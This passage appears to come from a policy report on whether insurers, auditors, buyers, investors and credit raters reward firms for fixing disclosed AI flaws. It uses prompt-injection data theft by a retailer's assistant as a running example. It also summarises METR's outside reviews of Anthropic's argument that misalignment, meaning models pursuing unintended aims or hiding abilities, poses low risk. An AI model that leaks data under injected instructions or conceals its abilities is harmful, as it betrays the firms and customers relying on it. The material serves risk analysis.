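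Removing any one of the three abilities stops this kind of theft, but may also defeat the assistant's purpose. The retailer from the previous section could hardly use an assistant to handle refunds if the assistant couldn't read customers' messages. The retailer could compromise by having staff approve risky actions, but an insurer would have to judge how carefully the staff check them.

The same flaw can also cause much larger losses at one firm than at another. Suppose a museum uses the same AI model as the retailer, but only to answer questions about opening hours, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a successful prompt injection. If an attack would cost the retailer $5 million and the museum $2,000, their expected losses are $50,000 and $20 a year. A single severity score for the model would be badly wrong for at least one of them. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) therefore places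 AI systems on a scale that includes how much authority a firm has delegated to them.

Any rating can also go out of date within the policy year if the developer replaces the model or the retailer lets the assistant issue larger refunds. Either change could affect the risk more than the flaw the insurer assessed.

### Few claims, and incident data about other things

Joerg Proeve, a consultant who has worked for several insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that there are still few AI liability claims. Researchers have therefore used public reports of incidents and lawsuits instead, but most of these have little to do with flaws in the AI systems that ordinary firms use.

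Sasha Romanosky, who led the study of cyber insurers' rate filings, and Celine Robinson examined two such collections for the research institute RAND. Their September 2026 report covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 84% of the incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 60% of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits involved all other problems, including model errors, security flaws and discrimination.

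Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that firms that merely use AI barely appear in these data. This is weak evidence that they are safe. Neither collection records how many firms used AI in the same way without trouble, so an insurer can't calculate a claim rate. A firm that quietly compensates a customer may never appear, and an investigator may record a theft by prompt injection as an ordinary data breach. EchoLeak has no known victims, so it would add nothing to a count of losses.

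The mix of lawsuits also depends heavily on what the researchers count. The broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Patent and copyright claims made up only 23% of its cases, compared with RAND's 60% for intellectual property and training. Gallagher may have included more kinds of AI. Insurers would estimate the risk very differently depending on which set of lawsuits they used for pricing.

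Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to underwriters, examined 357 public AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 to see whether standard cyber defences would have helped. In 329 of them (92%), no such defence would plausibly have prevented or much reduced the harm, she told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login does not stop an authorised AI system from making a bad decision.

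The 92% figure may be less relevant to insured firms than it seems. Kenneally drew on databases including the one RAND examined, where most incidents are misinformation and deepfakes. Better security inside a company rarely stops outsiders from making deepfakes. But her central point still applies to the retailer, whose staff approvals would not appear on an ordinary cyber insurance checklist.

The largest known AI loss also did not involve a security flaw. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers who learn mainly from such cases will base premiums on how developers gather training data, so a developer would not get a lower premium for making its model more resistant to prompt injection.

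### Policies that leave AI out

RAND sorts insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those that have taken no position. The last group is the largest. Its policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so any cover they provide is silent. Romanosky and Robinson inferred the size of this group by elimination, after finding the exclusions in licensed insurers' filings and no standalone AI policies. Surplus lines insurers mostly don't file their forms, so the filings can't show how common AI cover is there.

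Suppose a prompt injection makes the retailer's assistant release customers' data. A cyber policy is the most promising source of payment. *The End of 'Silent AI'*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of AI cover for now, because many insurers treat AI as another way for familiar attacks to happen. But Leung and colleagues note that some policies pay only for unauthorised access to a computer system, and lawyers could disagree about whether prompt injection qualifies. The attacker may never have logged in, and the assistant had permission to read the data.

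If the retailer's customers or shareholders sue, other policies may apply. Fenwick explains that cover usually depends on the legal claim, not the technology. A software maker might claim under its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in the products and services it sells. Directors accused of misleading investors about the assistant would claim under their directors and officers policy. One flaw could therefore lead to claims under several policies, each with different gaps.

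Romanosky and Robinson conclude that a silent policy may still pay, but that disputes are more likely. This silence also weakens the retailer's reason to fix the flaw, much like an exclusion that the insurer may not be able to enforce. An insurer that never asked about the assistant can't reward the retailer for making it safer.

### The exclusions of 2026

Insurers fear that one AI error could produce thousands of claims. *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted inspection system that passes a whole run of faulty products before anyone notices. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), now owned by the data company Verisk, issued the first standard response, having also written the year-2000 exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ISO's generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures people or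 damages their property.

| Form | What it removes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and finished work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk says the forms let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". Data theft through prompt injection is mainly a matter for cyber insurance, so these forms would seldom affect who pays for it. They would matter more if the retailer's assistant gave a customer dangerous advice about a product.

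Some insurers have gone much further. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies bars claims arising from any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance buyers. According to Insurance Journal, it also applies to a firm's failure to recognise AI content made by someone else. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. If an employee used a chatbot to draft one paragraph of a disputed contract, an insurer might argue that the exclusion applied.

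State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from general liability cover, according to reporting by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates that reporting to April 2026.

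Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, and that 2,369 were in force. One insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 of these records. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. Rosanes traces the records to six ISO forms, more than the three general liability forms in the table.

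The number of policies that contain the exclusions is unknown. ISO's standard forms underlie more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these optional exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know either. Kenneally warns that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an underwriter who can't exclude an uncertain risk might refuse the customer altogether. This is a reasonable argument for making exclusions available, since a shop with a small chatbot still needs cover for customers who slip on its floor. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warns that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Alana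 McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects most kinds of insurance to adopt some form of AI exclusion quickly, though competition may hold some insurers back. She also says that no leading court case yet shows how judges will interpret the wording.

These exclusions apply whether or not the firm has fixed its flaws. A retailer that knows it has no cover has a good reason to pay for staff approvals. But Kenneally says many firms have lost cover without realising it. A retailer that wrongly believes it is covered expects the approvals to save it only $5,000 a year, so it skips them, as a fully insured retailer would, and then bears the whole $5 million loss if an attack succeeds.

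### What affirmative cover offers

Affirmative cover explicitly includes at least some AI losses. PYMNTS reports that standalone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars. These figures don't show what a given amount of cover costs, because the premiums aren't matched to the limits. The highest limit is a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as "immaterial".

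Firms say they want more AI cover. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), published by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, reports a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Their answers don't commit them to buying it, and an extra 10% may not be enough to cover the losses. On the distribution company's $35,000 premium, it would bring in $3,500, enough to pay for a $2 million loss once every 571 years, before any expenses. Firms that had already suffered serious AI failures also wanted cover more than others did, so an insurer that charged everyone the same could attract the riskiest firms.

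To avoid this, an insurer needs a way to tell applicants apart. An executive at Gallagher Re, quoted in The Royal Gazette, asked whether underwriters should study lawsuits or connect to clients' AI systems and "stress-test them". Some insurers now do at least one of these, but many do neither.

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. It works much like a warranty and pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed standard. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. It draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 and relies on data about AI lawsuits. Cowbell added AI factors to its cyber risk ratings in July 2026.

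Other products cover AI without much assessment of the AI itself. Technology companies can buy errors and omissions insurance from Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox with an AI endorsement, an added clause that changes the cover. Proeve reports that the premium for such a policy depends on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, as it would for payroll software. Two companies that match on these factors would therefore pay the same even if only one had tested its model thoroughly.

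Most AI underwriting relies on questions about governance, such as who approves a new system and whether people oversee its decisions. An insurer could learn more about the retailer's staff approvals from such questions than from a scan of its website. An outsider might learn something about a public chatbot's resistance to prompt injection, but not what data it can reach or how large a refund it can issue. However, applicants can give wrong answers. Proeve says that about half of the cyber insurance applicants who claimed to use multi-factor authentication had not set it up properly, and that insurers began to verify such answers only after the ransomware losses.

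Jia and colleagues recommend building continuous monitoring into policies, and report that some insurers now conduct something like a technical audit of AI systems before they offer cover. Policyholders have reason to resist this because they worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers have reason to resist it too, because they worry about being responsible for what they find. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer could be sued if it discovers a flaw in a client's network and does nothing. Insurers have even less reason to want to know about an AI flaw, since there may be no patch to recommend.

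Coverage can look broader in marketing than it turns out to be when a customer makes a claim. Leung and colleagues list 55 threats, of which AIUC, a specialist AI insurer, appeared to cover 44, Coalition's AI endorsement 41, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re's aiSure 12. They treat these counts as upper bounds because a threat could count as covered if a product page named it. Munich Re's count may be lower partly because its promise is more precise. None of the products expressly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta, and none appeared to base its price on how a firm configures its AI system. Leung and colleagues think insurers should first use configuration to decide whom to cover and on what conditions.

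### AIUC-1 and certification

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes closest to tying insurance to tests of AI systems. It promotes a standard, AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. According to Proeve, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system, certifies it and then adds insurance with limits of up to $50 million. The insurer Beazley backs the policies, and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs was the first customer AIUC named publicly.

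Thousands of tests are better evidence than one firm's short claims record. If a system withstands all 3,000 simulated attacks, the 3/n rule used earlier for claims puts the chance that a single attack succeeds at probably below 0.1%. But at 0.1%, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate also holds only if real attacks resemble the simulated ones, and attackers look for methods that the testers missed. The result applies only to the version AIUC tested, with the permissions it had at the time.

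The certificate appears to be mainly a condition for getting cover. If a known flaw made a system fail certification, fixing the flaw could make the developer insurable, which may be worth far more than a small discount. It is much less clear whether a developer that passes easily gets a lower premium, a higher limit or a smaller retention than one that barely passes. Proeve has seen no public demonstration, from AIUC or anyone else, of how insurers turn a test result into an expected loss and then a price.

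AIUC also has a commercial interest in the standard, because it sells the accompanying insurance. Proeve argues that test data are not independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. An insurer has a strong reason to test honestly when it pays for its own mistakes, but that reason is weaker when another company carries much of the risk, as Beazley does here. AIUC could still lose Beazley's support if its tests proved too lenient. Proeve wants a body that stands between the two sides, as a rating agency is meant to, although lenders face a similar question about independence when a borrower has paid for its own credit rating.

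### Whether current AI tests are good enough for insurers

Gallagher Re doubts that insurers can rely on most existing AI tests, arguing in its June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, that evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Most are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re told Global Reinsurance that insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together.

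Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) argues that a model can score well on benchmarks and still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions. Developers may train models on the test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Pursuing the same benchmarks may also make models more alike, so that they share weaknesses, and the tests don't measure whether the models would fail at the same time. A fixed set of questions also can't represent everything that users type.

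When most leading models score very high on a benchmark, an underwriter also can't use the results to tell a safer customer from a riskier one. One model from early 2026 scored about 95% on a science benchmark, and a slightly older one scored about 98% on a programming benchmark. Gallagher Re would prefer tests that use realistic and hostile inputs and are repeated as developers update their models. It sees progress in newer evaluations by the research group Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, including one that checks whether a model guesses when it lacks the information to answer.

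Running one of Artificial Analysis's test suites on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is too much to spend on a policy with a premium of a few hundred dollars. If 1,000 insured firms use the same model, though, one test costs about $5 per firm. Shared testing could therefore solve part of the problem cheaply, but it would reveal little about the retailer's own settings, which determine how much damage a successful attack can do.

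The report's title refers to Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to selected partners. Gallagher Re worries that insurers won't be able to price models that independent evaluators can't examine. Restricted release can still allow outside testing, as when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, but it gives the developer more control over who tests the model. Pocock warns that insurers without better evidence may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. This would favor the few largest developers, and more insured firms would depend on the same models.

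The best reply to Gallagher Re is that insurers have rarely waited for good tests before selling cover. CSIS notes that cyber insurance matured without reliable ways to verify a firm's risk. Jia and colleagues recommend starting with small, limited products and learning from them. But cyber insurers also suffered ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021 because they had trusted firms' unverified answers.

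Gallagher Re's research found that cyber scans identified the riskiest firms but little else. This suggests that a rough AI test might be good enough to reject the worst systems long before it could support a precise discount. Someone would still have to compare the test's results with real claims, as Gallagher Re did for the scans, and there are not yet enough AI claims to do so.

### What fixing a flaw changes

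The table shows the likely effect of a firm fixing a disclosed AI flaw before any loss. The entries are inferences from how sellers and outside observers describe the products, because full pricing formulas are rarely public.

| Product | Effect on the price | Effect on the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Older liability policy with no AI wording | None | None |
| General liability with an ISO AI exclusion | None | None; the exclusion stays |
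| Liability policy with Berkley's absolute exclusion | None | None; the exclusion stays |
| Ordinary cyber policy | Usually none | Possible if the firm itself has to install a patch |
| Errors and omissions policy with a simple AI endorsement | None | None |
| Cowbell's cyber policy | Possible, through its AI factors | Unclear |
| Testudo's liability policy | Unlikely until lawsuits reflect the change | Unclear |
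| Munich Re's aiSure | Possible if measured performance improves | Possible for the same reason |
| Armilla's liability policy | Possible after an evaluation | Possible, including whether the firm gets cover |
| AIUC's liability policy | No published link | Likely if the flaw stood in the way of certification |

In most of the market, premiums depend on headcount and revenue, so a flaw in an AI system won't change them, however long the insurer waits, unless it leads to claims. In ordinary cyber insurance, by contrast, pricing lags, but claims or scans may eventually change the price. The products that could respond to an AI flaw sooner all require somebody to examine the system, and together they collect very little premium.

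An insurer can create a strong incentive to fix a flaw by making the fix a condition of cover. Suppose the retailer's existing policies exclude AI, and a specialist insurer will cover AI losses, with a $500,000 retention, only if staff approve risky actions. With the approvals in place, the insurer expects to pay $45,000 a year in claims and charges $60,000 to allow for expenses and profit. Approvals, premium and retained losses then cost the retailer $95,000 a year on average. Keeping the approvals without buying insurance would cost it $80,000, so it will buy the policy if avoiding most of a possible $5 million loss is worth an extra $15,000 a year.

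The condition keeps the retailer careful after it becomes insured, at least up to the level the insurer demands. But suppose that two months into the policy, researchers disclose a new way around the approvals. Unless the contract requires another test or a prompt response, the retailer keeps its cover at the same price until renewal. Even then, the insurer will charge for the new flaw only if it tests for it in its next evaluation.

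## How auditors, buyers and investors respond to disclosed flaws

Customers, investors and auditors can respond to a new flaw at an AI company without waiting for an insurance renewal date. A customer can delay signing a contract, and a shareholder can sell within minutes of reading the news. Auditors respond more slowly, but they have access to the company's internal information.

Auditors, buyers and investors did little to stop one of the best-known failures to patch a disclosed flaw, at the credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw and released a patch. Equifax failed to install it on one system, and from May intruders used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. A unit of the accounting firm EY had earlier certified Equifax's information security. Shareholders reacted only in September,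 when Equifax announced the breach.

### What auditors check

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls and, if the supplier wishes, its controls for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also check whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The supplier chooses the accountants, pays them and decides which systems they examine.

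The accountants mainly test whether the supplier follows its own procedures, so an unfixed flaw doesn't automatically change the result. Suppose a supplier promises to install critical patches within 30 days, and installs 10 out of 200 late. If the accountants check a random 25, they have about a 25% chance of missing all the late ones. If they find one, they list it as an exception, but can still give a clean opinion if they think other controls made up for it. A weakness in an AI model may not breach any procedure if there is no patch for it.

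Certificates for AI management have the same limitation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, a certification body checks whether a firm has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and acts on its findings. The firm pays the certification body, and the certificate normally lasts three years with yearly checks. AIUC attacks the model when it certifies against its own standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this. A firm could therefore record a prompt-injection weakness, decide to accept the risk and keep its certificate.

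A certificate is also a coarse price signal because it doesn't show how narrowly a firm passed, and careless firms may want certificates most. Edelman (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked little before awarding the seal, so the finding applies to weak certificates, and a demanding audit could have the opposite effect.

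The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013). Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. The result suggests that audits can lead firms to fix problems when the auditor doesn't depend on the firm for work, although smoke is easier to measure than software security.

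### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have begun to undergo a different kind of outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument in eight claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. One claim is that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and another is that Anthropic would probably limit the harm if some kinds of misalignment appeared.

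*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter, which led it to revise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

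The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. A policy or contract based on the review might stay sound for a while if good safeguards keep the risk low, but the next model could make the review obsolete if the risk is low because the current model has limited abilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

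It is hard to identify any consequence of the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But this announcement came five days before METR published the review, and Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment the month before. Anthropic may have seen a draft by then, but there is no evidence that the draft prompted the change.

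METR used its wider access for two more publications on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers move faster.

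Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic attributed it to expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones. METR's work has also affected what Anthropic publishes. After reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed.

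METR therefore reached a judgment roughly two months after the August report, without any losses to study. But a poor review would cost Anthropic money only if somebody else acted on it, for example by refusing to buy.

### Large buyers

Some large buyers do refuse AI products they consider risky. In March 2024, before any leak was known, the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because its cybersecurity office thought the assistant might leak House data to outside cloud services. About 18 months later, the House announced that staff would get a version with stronger data protections.

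Bloomberg reported in December 2024 that Amazon had delayed its own rollout of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software, for a year. After Russian hackers broke into Microsoft employees' email, Amazon studied the product and asked for better access controls and better records of what users did. Amazon had reportedly agreed to spend about $1 billion over five years, so Microsoft had a good reason to make the changes.

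These cases show that buyers can force changes, but not how often they do. Most buyers rely on questionnaires. In a 2020 survey by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, only 14% of the people who manage supplier risk were highly confident that suppliers' answers matched their actual security. RiskRecon sells outside security ratings, so it benefits from doubts about questionnaires. But insurers also had trouble relying on applicants' answers about multi-factor authentication.

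There is little independent evidence that questionnaires or ratings change which supplier a firm chooses. A buyer may pick a product before its security staff send the questionnaire, and the staff may then negotiate over a few answers rather than reject the supplier. Those negotiations can still improve security, but a study that looked only at which supplier won the contract could easily miss the improvement.

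The effect of published AI tests is also hard to separate from the effect of other concerns. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it blocked none. Several governments soon barred DeepSeek from official devices, but mainly cited data handling and possible access by the Chinese state. DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store a few days before Cisco published the test.

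Even a large buyer has little power over a supplier it can't replace. Weeks after Equifax announced its breach, the US tax agency gave the company a $7.25 million contract to verify taxpayers' identities. The agency said it needed the contract to keep the service running while it resolved a dispute over a replacement. It suspended the contract in October 2017, after reports of malicious software on an Equifax web page.

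### Consumers

Consumers rarely leave a company, even after their own data have been stolen from it. In a survey that RAND published in 2016, Ablon, Romanosky and colleagues found that 11% of people who had received a breach notice stopped dealing with the company. Most recipients were satisfied with the company's response. Some who stayed may have had no good alternative, and most people whose data Equifax lost had never chosen to deal with it.

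Purchase records suggest that customers respond to breaches more than they report. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) studied a retailer after a breach and found that affected customers spent significantly less. Many moved from the breached part of the business to another part of the same retailer, so the company kept some of the sales.

Both results concern breaches. A consumer who reads about an unexploited flaw in a chatbot has much less reason to switch, and usually can't tell whether a rival's chatbot has the same flaw.

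### Who pays under AI contracts

Standard AI contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. Business terms commonly limit the developer's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, rule out claims for lost profit and offer no warranty that a model's answers will be correct. But many developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Consumer terms are stricter. OpenAI's, for example, have limited its liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

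Suppose the retailer from earlier sections pays a developer $60,000 a year for the model behind its assistant, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at 12 months of fees. If a prompt injection causes a $5 million loss, the developer pays at most $60,000, or 1.2% of it. If the developer halved the yearly chance of that loss from 2% to 1%, the retailer and its insurer would save about $49,400 a year on average, and the developer would save only $600.

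The threat of losing the customer is a much stronger incentive. If the developer keeps half the fee as profit, losing the retailer would cost it $30,000 a year. A large buyer can also negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches. With a cap of five times the yearly fee, halving the risk of a breach would save the developer $3,000 a year.

Small liabilities can add up if one fix protects every customer. With 10,000 customers like the retailer, the developer would save $6 million a year even under the basic cap, enough to pay for a substantial repair. But the same repair would reduce total losses by $500 million a year, so the developer would still turn down many repairs that would prevent more in losses than they cost.

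### Share prices after flaws and breaches

Shareholders can react to a flaw before any customer leaves. Researchers measure this reaction with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's movement that day. For a single company, the comparison is usually inconclusive. If its shares ordinarily rise or fall by 2% a day independently of the market, researchers cannot attribute a 0.6% fall to one piece of news. Averaging over 147 announcements reduces the uncertainty from such movements to only about 0.16 percentage points.

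Telang and Wattal studied 147 announcements, from newspapers and industry sources, of flaws in the products of 18 software makers between 1999 and 2004. The maker's shares fell by about 0.6% on average, or $860 million in market value. They fell further when the maker had no patch ready, when the flaw was severe and when it could expose confidential data. Smaller makers and those with more competition also lost more. Whether the maker or an outsider had found the flaw made no significant difference.

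The dollar figure implies an average market value of about $143 billion, so very large companies must have dominated the average. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6% fall is still $60 million, more than most patches cost. The larger fall for unpatched flaws also gives a maker some reason to have a fix ready before a flaw becomes public.

That result can't apply to every flaw published today. If a software maker disclosed 200 flaws in a year and lost 0.6% of its value each time, it would lose 70% in total. Telang and Wattal studied prominent flaws from more than 20 years ago, when such announcements were rarer. Investors may now expect a steady flow of flaws and react only to unusual ones. They also can't react to flaws they don't know about, so a maker that keeps a flaw secret avoids a fall in its share price until the flaw becomes public.

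Most later research covers breaches rather than flaws, and its results are mixed.

| Study | What happened to the firms | Effect on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Telang and Wattal | Disclosure of a flaw in their software | Fall of about 0.6% |
| Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) | Security breach | Fall of about 2.1% within two days |
| Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) | Successful cyberattack | Significant fall when attackers took consumers' financial information |

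Other researchers have found no significant effect on share prices, or a fall that soon reversed. Spanos and Angelis (2016) reviewed this literature and found that about three-quarters of the studies reported a significant effect. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the proportion may be lower once unpublished studies are counted. The studies also cover different periods and kinds of attack, and few repeat an earlier test.

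In an extreme case, Equifax's shares fell by about 14% the day after it announced its breach and by about a third within a week, and they took roughly two years to recover. But the shares hadn't moved when the Struts flaw became public six months earlier, because outsiders couldn't know that Equifax had left a system unpatched. The non-profit foundation behind Struts has no shares. A share price therefore couldn't have given Equifax or the foundation a reason to act before the theft.

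Since 2023, US rules have made breaches more visible to investors. A listed company has four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. Each year it must also describe how it manages cyber risk, but it doesn't have to list its unfixed flaws.

### Credit raters

Credit raters judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and a lower rating usually means a higher interest rate. S&P announced in 2015 that it could downgrade a bank with weak cyber defences even before an attack. Moody's publishes comparisons of cyber risk across sectors, and in 2021 it invested $250 million in Bitsight, the ratings firm whose scans Gallagher Re matched with claims. Raters therefore have some of the data they would need to downgrade a borrower before an attack.

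The clearest cases come after an incident. In May 2019, Moody's lowered its outlook for Equifax from stable to negative, 20 months after the company announced the breach and 26 months after the Struts flaw became public. Moody's said it had never before named a cyberattack as a factor in an outlook change. It cited large legal costs and heavy spending on security, so the cost of repairs helped to worsen the outlook. Kamiya and colleagues also found that ratings deteriorated after attacks that stole consumers' financial information.

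This delay is partly reasonable. Lenders care about a flaw only if it could stop the borrower from repaying, and a profitable company can survive an expensive breach. When a downgrade comes, it can be costly. If it raises the interest rate by half a percentage point, a company refinancing $2 billion of debt pays an extra $10 million a year.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is an unusually prominent example of a developer seeking investment while disclosing extreme risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

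The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, and Mills's chart shows 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing covers little of the risk to people other than investors. That is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but it means they can read all of it and learn little about harm that shareholders won't pay for.

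The warnings continued until the sale.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment argument |
| 26 October | Journalists report on the risk factors in Anthropic's filing |
| 5 November | METR publishes its findings on AI research |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met its early-warning threshold |
| 18 November | Critics publish a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company"; Anthropic sets its share price |
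| 19 November | Trading begins |

The Center for AI Safety organised the critics' statement. Its signers included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 each (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading*). It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a separate private sale (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). After the first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

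Anthropic was able to raise money despite the warnings, but they may still have affected the price. Without them, investors might have paid more, or they might have paid less, since a warning about powerful AI is partly a claim about how valuable the product could become. There was no earlier market price for comparison, and investors were also responding to news about growth and profits.

Even now that the shares trade, a large effect could go unnoticed. If their price ordinarily moves by 3% a day, a fall of less than about 6% after a bad review would be hard to tell from chance. At a market value of $1.75 trillion, a 6% fall is about $105 billion.

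Any effect on the cost of capital, the return that investors demand, could still matter to Anthropic. A 1% lower share price would have reduced the money it raised by about $810 million, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. Research suggests that investors may demand extra return for ordinary cyber risk. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023) scored US companies by how closely their risk disclosures resembled those of companies that were later hacked. Shares of the high-risk companies returned up to 8.3% a year more than others. This is consistent with a higher cost of capital, but it could also reflect other differences between the companies, and nobody has shown the same for AI safety.

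Investors have little reason to price in the worst outcomes. If an AI failure would ruin one developer without harming its competitors, shareholders can protect themselves by selling, but no other investment would protect them from a failure that killed most people. A share's price mainly reflects the futures in which somebody can still collect the profits, so even well-informed investors could largely ignore a risk of extinction.

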